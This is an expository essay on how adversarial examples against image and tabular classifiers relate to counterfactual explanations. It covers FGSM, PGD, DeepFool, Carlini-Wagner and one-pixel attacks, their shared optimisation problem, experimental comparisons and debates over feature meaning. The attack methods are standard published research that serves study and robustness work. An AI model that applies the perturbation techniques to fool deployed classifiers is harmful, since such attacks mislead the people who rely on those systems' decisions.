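# Adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations: how they are related, and what they show about a neural network's internal representations

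## Adversarial examples, counterfactual explanations and hidden layers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it; the change itself is an adversarial perturbation. A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision by presenting a similar input that the model classifies differently. Researchers in computer security study adversarial examples as a weakness of machine learning. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions understandable, produce counterfactual explanations for the people affected by those decisions. The two literatures developed largely separately, but adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations can be described in almost the same way, as small changes to an input that change a model's output.

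The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which the image-recognition network GoogLeNet had labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The pattern changed each pixel's value by at most 0.007 on the network's scale, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

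*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) illustrates a counterfactual explanation with a loan application. A lender's algorithm refuses a customer with an annual income of £30,000, and the lender tells the customer that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. The customer now knows that income counted and how far short theirs fell. People would regard the £45,000 figure as an explanation and the faint pattern over the panda as an attack.

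### From a score to a changed prediction

Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both involve a classifier, a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label. The numbers might be the pixel values of a photograph, or a loan applicant's income, open loans and so on. Most classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score. A network's "confidence" in a label is that label's score, rescaled so that the values for all the labels add up to 100%. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores tie, so a tiny change to the input can decide the label.

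Suppose a lender's model takes income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 5 for each open loan, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with an income of 30 and one open loan scores 25. The boundary is every combination of income and loans that scores exactly 40, so this applicant would reach it with an income of 45 and the same loan. A gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input rises. Here it is (1, −5), because another thousand pounds of income adds one point and another loan removes five. A neural network's gradient varies from input to input, but a standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes it efficiently.

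Engineers use the same gradients to train a network. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack as training with the roles exchanged, because the attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

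Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and used it on the panda. The method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. The perturbed input is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)), where x is the original input, y its correct label and L the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method central to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step moves the input beyond the permitted distance from the original, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

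Tiny changes to an image can alter a model's output because their effects add up across many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues considered a linear score, which is the sum of each pixel value multiplied by a weight. If a pattern moves each of n values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. This change grows with n even if ε stays the same. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so with ε at 0.007 and weights of size 0.01, the score moves by about 10.5. A random pattern of the same strength would typically move it by about 0.03, because most of its contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers dispute how much of their vulnerability to adversarial examples this arithmetic explains.

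*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's designers aimed for speed, not for the smallest perturbation that works. A counterfactual explanation such as "£45,000 would have been enough" needs the smallest change, or something close to it. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives this as one probable reason why almost nobody has used single gradient steps like FGSM's to generate counterfactual explanations.

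An image can have many different adversarial perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the runs ended at nearly the same loss, but the resulting perturbations were far apart and almost at right angles to one another.

### Distance and the data manifold

Whether a change is "small" or an input is "nearby" depends on the measure of distance. If an input of three numbers changes by (3, 0, −4), the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the individual changes, is 7. The L2 distance is straight-line distance, the square root of 9 + 0 + 16, which is 5. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the size of the largest single change, which is 4. For a change of (3, 3, 3), the L1 distance is 9, the L2 distance is about 5.2, and the L∞ distance is 3. The first change is therefore smaller by L1 but larger by L∞, and the two are nearly the same size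 by L2.

The choice of distance measure affects which changes a search finds. Minimising L1 tends to alter only a few numbers, which suits an explanation because one changed income is easier to understand than forty changed variables. A limit on L∞ lets every pixel change, as long as none changes much, which suits a change that people should not notice. Wachter and colleagues recommended starting with L1 and dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, a measure of how spread out its values are in the data. Without this kind of scaling, one pound of income and one open loan would count as equally large changes.

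An input can be close to a real one and still be unrealistic. MNIST, a dataset used in many of this field's experiments, consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so there are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images of this size, and nearly all of them look like static. Realistic inputs lie in a small region of the input space called the data manifold, which researchers picture as a thin curved surface. A change to an image can keep it on the manifold, such as closing the lower loop of a 5 to make a 6, or move it off the manifold, such as adding faint speckle to the 5.

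MNIST's training set has 60,000 images, so a network trained on it can only extrapolate over most of the input space. Freiesleben argues that this is likely to cause problems for any search for a close input with a different label. Training images of different classes lie far apart, and the space between them contains little data, so the search will probably end at an input unlike any training image, where the network is unreliable. No one can specify the manifold of natural photographs exactly, so methods that try to stay on it use substitutes, such as the distance to the nearest training example.

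### Inside the network

A neural network computes its scores in successive layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, their units are called neurons, and the number a neuron produces is its activation. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The first hidden layer turned a law student's race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score into 20 activations, and the second turned those into 20 more.

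The hidden representation of an input x at a given layer, written φ(x), is the vector of activations that x produces there. If x′ is a changed version of x, the displacement at that layer is φ(x′) − φ(x), which gives the distance and direction that the representation moved. Small changes to pixels can cause large displacements. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a warning for computer vision, where engineers often use the distance between hidden representations to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. The two panda pictures look identical, but the network puts them in different classes.

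A feature direction is a direction in a layer's activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as a curved stroke. An input's score for that property is the sum of the layer's activations, each multiplied by the corresponding component of the direction. A feature direction can, but need not, coincide with a single neuron. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons and those that scored highest along randomly chosen directions. One random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, and in general the random directions gave groups as coherent as the neurons did. They took this as a sign that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. But if almost any direction yields a group of similar-looking images, such a group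 is weak evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

A single neuron can respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) mentions one that activates for cats and foxes but also for cars. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network designed to separate such mixtures. It rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the layer has neurons, which reflects the hypothesis, called superposition, that networks store more features than a layer has dimensions. Training penalises both errors in reproducing the original vector and the use of many directions at once. Researchers then name each direction after inspecting the inputs that activate it, so the names are interpretations.

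In adversarial training, the training program searches for the permitted perturbations that raise the loss most on each batch of examples, then updates the network's parameters on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal as finding parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where L is the loss and δ ranges over all permitted perturbations. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, adversarial training reduced the error rate on digits perturbed with FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD and achieved more than 89% accuracy on attacked digits, but only 46% on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Adversarial training protects a network only against the kind and size of perturbation permitted during training.

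### Where the two ideas come from

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest change, in L2 distance, that would make a network return a label they had chosen, and they found a barely visible one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly when random noise had made them hardly readable, but tailored perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. These results contradicted the common assumption that a network which does well on new images must also be stable under small changes to those images. Theorists are still working out how general the weakness is. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026)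 gives a broad answer in its title.

Counterfactual explanations come from philosophical work on counterfactuals, which are conditionals about what would have happened if things had been different. Around 1970, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed an influential account of when these conditionals are true, using possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have been. On this account, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in the closest possible worlds in which A holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example of a match that nobody strikes. It would have lit if someone had struck it, even though matches need oxygen, because the room contains oxygen in the closest worlds in which someone strikes it. Lewis measured closeness by overall similarity to the actual world and, as Freiesleben recounts, conceded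 that this loosely specified notion was the theory's weak spot.

Wachter and colleagues applied the idea to automated decisions during a debate about whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They wanted explanations that would help a person understand a decision, contest it, or obtain a different one next time. They represent a possible world as a list of input values and measure the similarity between worlds as a distance between lists. The resulting explanation describes how the output depends on the input without describing the model's internal workings. They saw this as an advantage because a lender can give such an explanation without disclosing its model, and a customer can use it without understanding the model. However, the explanation is still a statement about the model, and acting on it is risky. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who works for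 years to reach the required salary, but the lender refuses again because the applicant is now too old.

### One procedure, two results

A search for the closest input with a different label can produce either the altered panda or the £45,000 income, so the search procedure alone does not explain how they differ. One view is that there is no mathematical difference, and that people use different names only because they use the results differently. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the altered numbers mean, since a person can understand an income as a reason but not the redness of a pixel. According to Freiesleben, the main difference concerns the true label, the class an input really belongs to. A model must misclassify an adversarial example, but it may well classify a counterfactual correctly. Wachter and colleagues focus on how distance is measured, and argue that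 work on adversarial perturbations has used unsuitable measures, which favour many small changes over a few intelligible ones.

Experiments have to determine whether the two kinds of change also differ inside the network. They look alike at the output because both carry the input across a decision boundary, so any internal difference must appear in how they shift the hidden-layer representations. The altered panda's hidden representation might move along the feature directions that distinguish real gibbons from real pandas, such as those for fur and limbs, or the image might reach the label "gibbon" through hidden representations that no photograph of a gibbon would produce.

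## The view that they are the same computation

On the simplest account, adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are mathematically the same. Wachter and colleagues came close to this position when they first proposed counterfactual explanations. They noted that computer-vision researchers had already studied the necessary techniques as adversarial perturbations. Their example was DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard that looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name". With a suitable measure of distance, finding the closest possible world in which the label differs is the same task as finding the smallest change that alters the label.

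Their definition of an explanation also supports this view. It starts from the idea that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would drop the belief were the fact otherwise. For example, a stranger's being a Capricorn might explain why someone trusts them, even though it is no reason to trust anybody. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation lists a model's input values and other values that would have produced a different output, and it can be true even if the model's reasoning is foolish. The altered panda meets this definition because it shows which pixel values would have made GoogLeNet return "gibbon". Anyone who denies that this is an explanation has to add a condition to the definition.

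### The shared optimisation problem

Both kinds of search start from an input x and look for a changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, s is the desired score and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing s, and the second penalises moving far from x. The number λ sets the balance between them. A large λ keeps x′ close to x even if the score falls short of s, while a small λ lets x′ move farther to reach s.

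Wachter and colleagues put the weight on the first term and raise it until the score is close enough to the target, which has the same effect as lowering λ here. They ran the search with Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, and found that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well. A search can settle on an answer that is better only than those nearby, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. They suggested giving the customer the other results as alternative explanations. Restarting PGD likewise gives attackers many adversarial examples for one input.

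Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimises c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′) while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The constant c corresponds to 1/λ. Wachter's squared term pulls the score towards exactly s, whereas ℓ falls to zero once x′ has the label that the attacker wants. If s is the score at the decision boundary, this difference hardly matters, because the distance term stops both searches there. DeepFool minimises the L2 distance subject to the constraint that the label changes, so it needs no penalty term.

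FGSM and PGD fix the permitted distance and maximise the loss, instead of minimising the distance needed to change the label. With a perfect search, the smallest permitted distance at which the attack succeeded would still equal the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Freiesleben rejects the claim that adversarial perturbations and counterfactual explanations are identical, but accepts that one method can generate both.

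*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of training networks that uses a single search to produce both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and distinguishes them by how far the search has gone. The program moves training examples by gradient descent, each towards a randomly chosen other class. It stores points from the unfinished part of the search, which the paper calls nascent counterfactuals, and uses them as adversarial examples. A point that reaches a preset probability for the new class counts as a mature explanation, and the program penalises the network if such points look unlike real members of that class.

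### Wachter's two reservations

Wachter and colleagues did not recommend using existing adversarial attacks unchanged to generate explanations. Their first reservation was that the attacks used unsuitable measures of distance.

They showed how much the distance measure matters using their small network that predicts law students' first-year grades. For one white student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, the network predicted above-average results. They searched for inputs that would have given an average prediction, changing only the distance measure between searches. With plain squared L2 distance, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. This distance treats one grade point and one exam point as equally large, although exam scores vary far more. When they rescaled each variable by its spread, the search returned 3.5 and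 33.1. With the scaled L1 distance that they recommended, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, to 32.4.

The second reservation was that an altered image may not show a possible world. Adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, and Wachter and colleagues thought it at least as important for a counterfactual to describe a possible world as to be close to the original. They concluded that researchers would need to understand the structure of natural images better before relying on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers.

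The search can also return impossible inputs for a table with only three columns. The law-school data record race as 0 or 1, but when the search could vary race freely, it returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. The researchers easily fixed this by running the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, then keeping the closer answer. The same fix doesn't work for photographs, because nobody can list the permitted values for a photograph.

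Neither reservation contradicts the claim that the two computations are the same. The first is a reason to use a different d, and the second is a reason to restrict x′. Both are choices within the shared problem, and an attacker can make them too. If Browne and Swift are right about meaning, however, no such choice is enough.

### The linear case

A linear score, f(x) = w · x + b, allows an exact comparison. Let δ be the change x′ − x, and let m = s − f(x) be the amount by which the score has to rise. With squared L2 distance, the sum to minimise becomes

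(w · δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²,

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of δ. Any part of δ at right angles to w makes the change longer without affecting the score, so the best δ is a multiple of w. Writing it as t · w turns the sum into (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖². The derivative with respect to t is zero when t = m / (‖w‖² + λ), which gives

δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + λ).

This change moves the score by m‖w‖² / (‖w‖² + λ), which is less than m for every positive λ. As λ approaches 0, the change in score approaches m and δ approaches m · w / ‖w‖².

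If the target is the decision boundary, then s = 0 and m = −f(x), so the limit is −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². This is the DeepFool step. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient at the current input, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives δ = c · w as long as that change does not overshoot the boundary, so it reaches the same point when c = m / ‖w‖². For larger c, δ stays the same, because moving past the boundary would add distance without reducing the loss.

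Suppose a lender scores applicants on income and savings, each measured in tens of thousands of pounds above some minimum. The weights are w = (3, 4), b is −10, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant at (0, 0) scores −10, so m is 10. Since ‖w‖² is 25, the L2 answer is 10 × (3, 4) / 25, or (1.2, 1.6). The lender could tell this applicant that £12,000 more income and £16,000 more savings would have been enough for approval. DeepFool would compute the same perturbation if it were used to attack the lender's model.

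With L1 distance, the nearest counterfactual changes only the variable with the largest weight. Here the change is (0, 2.5), or £25,000 more savings and the same income. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) includes a general formula that covers both cases. The nearest counterfactual lies in the direction that raises the score most per unit of distance, and its distance from the original is m divided by that rate. The rate is 4 for L1, 5 for L2 and 7 for L∞, so the distances are 2.5, 2 and about 1.43. The L∞ answer raises both variables by about 1.43, and FGSM likewise moves every input by the same amount. The same formula therefore gives a sparse explanation with L1, DeepFool's perturbation with L2 and a step in FGSM's direction with L∞.

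These derivations for Wachter's search and the two attacks come from Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. No nonzero λ makes the counterfactual reach the target score exactly, but their 2021 preprint gives an "optimal" λ of ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1) that supposedly does. For the lender's model this formula gives λ = 25/24, and the correct solution at that value is a change of (1.152, 1.536), which leaves the applicant at −0.4 and still refused. The researchers had dropped a factor of 1/λ when inverting a matrix. The conference version restores it, and the methods now agree exactly only in the limit as λ approaches 0. That version still describes λ as increasing during the search, but λ has to decrease because it multiplies the distance in the paper's formula.

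The same formula gives very different-looking results when there are many inputs. If the input is a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, the linear score's 10,000 weights are all 1 or −1, and the gap is again m = 10, then ‖w‖² is 10,000 and each pixel changes by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. No one could see the change or use it as advice. Only the number of inputs and the weights differ from the example that produced £12,000 and £16,000.

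Switching to L1 does not solve the problem in this example, because a visible change can be the same size as an invisible one. All the weights have the same size, so every efficient change has a total L1 size of 10, whether it switches ten suitable pixels between black and white or shifts all 10,000 by 0.001. Real networks have unequal gradients, which break such ties, but standard gradient-based counterfactual methods still tend to produce adversarial examples when applied to images. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) reports this tendency and restricts the search to a model of the data manifold to avoid it.

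On the identity view, this arithmetic explains why the two literatures look so different. Researchers who study explanations mostly work with tables of a few meaningful variables, while researchers who study attacks mostly work with images, and the two kinds of data produce different kinds of answers.

### Searches that keep inputs realistic

Many counterfactual methods are designed to return realistic inputs as well as to minimise distance. Some attacks are also restricted to realistic inputs, so this restriction does not by itself distinguish counterfactual methods from attacks.

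C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method that Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci published in 2020, uses an autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that learns to compress a record into a short code and a decoder that learns to reconstruct the record from the code. Because the decoder has learned from real records, its outputs tend to resemble them. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change to the code that makes the classifier give the decoded record a different label. The natural adversarial attack, which Zhao, Dua and Singh proposed in 2018, also searches for the nearest code whose output gets a different label, but it uses another type of generator.

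Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same encoder and decoder and C-CHVAE holds no variable fixed. The proof substitutes z′ − z for the change that C-CHVAE makes to the code, where z is the code of the original input and z′ is the new code. C-CHVAE then minimises the length of z′ − z, which is the same distance from z to z′ that the attack minimises. Both methods also require the decoded z′ to have a different label from the original input.

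In practice, both methods sample codes at random and widen the search until they find a code that succeeds, so they can return different points. The paper bounds the distance between the two results by L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the search radii at which the methods succeeded and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. This bound is weak evidence of similarity, since any two codes within those radii satisfy it, whatever their labels. The identical objectives are stronger evidence, and they show that requiring realistic results does not by itself turn an attack into an explanation, because an attacker can require them too.

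### A connection through logic

The overlap also appears when a model is described in formal logic, without gradients or random sampling. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) define an explanation as a minimal set of input values that guarantees a prediction, whatever the other inputs are. A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different prediction. They proved that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample on at least one input, so a complete list of either is enough to compute the other. For example, in a model that predicts whether a restaurant customer will wait for a table, "some customers are present and the estimated wait is not over 60 minutes" guarantees a yes, "the wait is over 60 minutes" guarantees a no, and the two conflict on the waiting time. To obtain an adversarial example, they take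 the counterexample closest to a given input, impose its values and leave everything else unchanged. They tried this on small networks that distinguish handwritten 5s from 6s in black and white. For one 5, they let 20 chosen pixels vary. Any one of those pixels guaranteed the label "5" if it was black, and the only counterexample made all 20 white, which produced a "6". The method requires a lot of computation, because some steps are NP-hard (no known algorithm solves them quickly in every case) and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. The explanations in this result also differ from counterfactual explanations, because they state what is sufficient for a decision. Counterfactual explanations instead match the adversarial examples, and they do so by definition, since the paper defines an adversarial example as the closest input with a different prediction and does not require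 that prediction to be wrong.

Later work in this line uses the two vocabularies interchangeably. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) defines a "counterfactual" as any input within a permitted L∞ distance that receives a different label, and uses an adversarial attack to speed up the search for such inputs. The program sorts pixels into those it can prove harmless, those that change the label when altered together with pixels it has already set aside, and those it cannot decide in the time available. On a network with about 230,000 nonlinear units, the second group covered a small part of one handwritten digit and pointed to a readable change from one digit to another. The attack therefore helped produce an explanation, but the network came from research on training provably robust models, so the result may be due as much to the network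 as to the search.

### Tests on income, bail and credit data

Methods with identical objectives can still produce different results, because in practice they stop early, clip values and search imperfectly. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore compared the outputs of two counterfactual methods (Wachter's search and C-CHVAE) with those of three attacks (Carlini and Wagner's, DeepFool and the natural adversarial attack).

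They used three datasets about people. Adult contains 48,842 records, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS describes 10,000 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether to release them on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, which has a linear score, and a neural network with hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 neurons. They searched only for changes that would turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. They also ran the methods on artificial data with two variables, where the points from Wachter's search and DeepFool coincided exactly and those from Carlini and Wagner's attack lay close by.

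They first tested upper bounds on the distance between a counterfactual and an adversarial example. These bounds cover cases in which λ is not close to 0 or the constants do not match. They shrink as the original score approaches the target, so the methods should agree most closely for people who narrowly missed a favourable decision. No result violated a bound, including those for the networks, where the researchers replaced the score with a local linear approximation. But the bounds are so loose that staying under them doesn't show much about how similar two results are. As λ approaches 0, the bound for Wachter's search grows without limit, even when the actual distance shrinks to zero, because it allows for changes at right angles to w that neither method makes.

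The matching measure, which is more direct, is the share of test inputs for which the L2 distance between the two results, divided by the square root of the number of variables, is below a threshold θ. The researchers scaled every variable to run from 0 to 1, so θ = 0.02 allows a typical difference of 2% of a variable's range. They also tried 0.05 and 0.1. Wachter's search matched both DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack well even at low thresholds. C-CHVAE matched the natural adversarial attack better than it matched the gradient-based attacks.

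Pawelczyk and colleagues also calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two methods rank the variables by the changes each method made to them. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The table gives the averages they reported. The first three columns of figures compare methods from the same family, either gradient-based or autoencoder-based, and the last column gives the range for pairs from different families.

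| Data and model | Wachter's search and Carlini–Wagner | Wachter's search and DeepFool | C-CHVAE and natural adversarial attack | Pairs from different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
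| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

The correlations are about 0.9 to 1.0 within a family, and lower across families in every row. How a method searches therefore predicts its output better than whether its designers meant it to attack or to explain. This result is the best experimental support for the identity view. The researchers found it troubling and asked whether organisations that issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models.

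For logistic regression, the correlation between Wachter's search and DeepFool should in theory be exactly 1, since both changes should be positive multiples of w. The measured values of 0.91 and 0.92 must therefore be lower because of how the programs run. Adam is one likely cause, because it rescales the steps for each variable separately and can drift away from the direction of w. The correlations between C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack are high partly because both methods used the same autoencoder in the test.

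The comparison also left out much of what distinguishes counterfactual methods in practice. Every method measured distance by L2, although Wachter and colleagues had recommended a weighted L1. In the lender's example, this choice can change the advice from "more income and more savings" to "more savings". The researchers also let every variable change, including ones that applicants cannot act on, such as age and race. They argue that their analysis can accommodate weights and fixed variables, and a gradient method can fix a variable by leaving it out of the gradient. However, an attacker has no reason to keep variables fixed unless they are also limited in what they can alter.

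It is uncertain how far the findings extend beyond small models and tabular data. The networks were only about one percentage point more accurate than the logistic regressions on each dataset, so learning strongly curved decision boundaries would have done little to improve their accuracy. The derivations also assume that the score is close to linear between the original input and the changed one. In a large image network, the gradient can vary along that path, so two searches that start in the same direction can end at different inputs.

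Pawelczyk and colleagues compared inputs and did not measure the hidden layers. No measurement is needed when an attack and a counterfactual method return exactly the same input, because a trained classifier normally computes the same hidden representation whenever it receives the same input. The displacement is therefore the same at every layer, whatever the purpose of the search. But two results that differ slightly and count as equal at θ = 0.02 could still be far apart in the hidden layers.

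## The view that the meaning of the features makes the difference

Browne and Swift accept that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations come from formally equivalent searches. They then have to explain why the search produces a sentence anyone can follow for a loan decision, but a change nobody can make sense of for a photograph. They call this gap the explanatory divide. They propose that a change explains a decision only if the altered numbers mean something to the person receiving the explanation. They begin their argument by rejecting the two reservations of Wachter and colleagues, about distance and about possible worlds.

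### A visible change that explains nothing

Browne and Swift agree that changing a few variables makes a better explanation than changing many, but they deny that this is enough. Their evidence is an attack that alters a single pixel, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) described in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Each candidate perturbation is five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its new colour. The program starts with 400 random candidates and combines them to make 400 more. It then compares each new candidate with an old one, keeps the better of the two, and repeats the process up to 100 times. It uses only the network's output probabilities, not its gradients.

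The attack limits how many pixels change but not how much they change. On average it moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by about half its range, so a person can often see the altered dot. For one picture of a dog, Su and colleagues found single-pixel changes that produced each of the nine other labels in the dataset, including "truck" and "airplane". Each of these changes supports a true counterfactual of the form "if this pixel had been another colour, the network would have answered 'truck'", but nobody learns from it what the network treats as a sign of a truck.

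Browne and Swift write that changing one pixel is enough for an attack to succeed in the majority of cases. This is true of only one of the test sets, a version of CIFAR-10 in which many images were already blurred, rotated or otherwise damaged. The attack succeeded on 64% to 73% of that set, depending on the network, compared with 23% to 35% of the original CIFAR-10 images and 16% of larger photographs from ImageNet. The argument does not depend on these rates, since a single sparse, visible change that explains nothing shows that sparsity is not enough for an explanation. The argument is weaker against distance in general, because the number of altered pixels is only one possible measure of distance.

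### Printed and photographed images

The second reservation was that an adversarial image may not show a possible world. Browne and Swift see some truth in this, because a pattern with such specific effects is unlikely to arise by chance. But manipulated images are now common, and an attacker can place one where a camera will see it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) photographed adversarial images with a mobile phone and gave the photographs to an ImageNet classifier, which still misclassified a large fraction of them.

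Later work suggests that attacks using printed images are less reliable than this result implies. A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), notes that the printed images seemed to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) followed the same procedure with six printed images, changing each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255. Printing destroyed the ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations, and the network classified the photographs correctly. But attacks that accounted for the effects of the printer and camera often reduced accuracy to zero.

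Printed adversarial images therefore exist, though the attacker may have to design them for the printer. This refutes the claim that they are impossible, but Wachter and colleagues were mainly concerned with whether the altered image resembles real ones, and a carefully designed printed pattern can be unlike any photograph in the training data. The comparison of C-CHVAE with the natural adversarial attack supports Browne and Swift's conclusion better, because both methods require realistic results and the second is still an attack.

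### What the person already understands

Wachter and colleagues' examples use variables that people understood before any model used them, such as income, grades and body-mass index, and Browne and Swift argue that this is why the explanations work. A variable can explain a decision without being a good reason for it. If changing an applicant's race would have changed a hiring decision, that counterfactual explains the decision, even if it also gives everyone a reason to disregard the decision. In a photograph labelled "building", by contrast, the features that a person would consider relevant, such as walls and windows, are spread across the pixels, and Browne and Swift think that neither sparse nor dense changes to pixels can isolate them.

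They connect this argument to Miller (2017), who reviewed research on how people explain things to one another in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and reached four main conclusions:

- Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- Explanations are selected. People pick one or two causes out of a possibly endless number.
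- Explanations are social. The speaker fits them to what the listener seems to believe.
- Probabilities matter less than causes, and a statistical generalisation rarely satisfies anyone unless a causal explanation comes with it.

The £45,000 income meets the first three criteria because it contrasts approval with refusal, involves only one variable, and is expressed in a term the customer knows. The one-pixel attack also contrasts two labels and involves only one variable, so it fails only the social criterion, which makes it a good test case for Browne and Swift. Of the three criteria, philosophers dispute the contrastive one most. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports David-Hillel Ruben's view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts without a special account. This dispute hardly affects Browne and Swift's argument, because attacks and explanations are equally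 contrastive.

If meaning depends on the listener, the same change can explain a decision to one person and not to another. Wachter and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for a network that scores women's risk of diabetes. According to one, a woman's score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3. A doctor could use this, but it would mean little more to many patients than a pixel value would.

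Meaningful variables are also not sufficient for an explanation. The law student whose counterfactual grade average was −1.6 knows what a grade average is, but no student could have a negative one. Browne and Swift's claim that "there can be no explanation without semantics" is therefore best read as stating a necessary condition. The values must make sense too, which raises the question of possible worlds again.

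### The hubcap neuron

Engineers could avoid the problem by giving networks only meaningful inputs, but they would lose a main advantage of deep learning, its ability to work on raw data such as pixels. Browne and Swift therefore look for meaning in the hidden layers. They point out that researchers use "semantics" loosely, sometimes for any internal representation and sometimes only for those that people can understand. In their usage, a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activation reliably correlates with the presence of whiskers. This makes meaning a matter of degree, which they accept because many ordinary concepts also have blurred edges, as Wittgenstein observed.

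With such units, an explanation of an image classification could have the same form as one of a loan decision. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" because neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". The explanation might not even require an altered picture.

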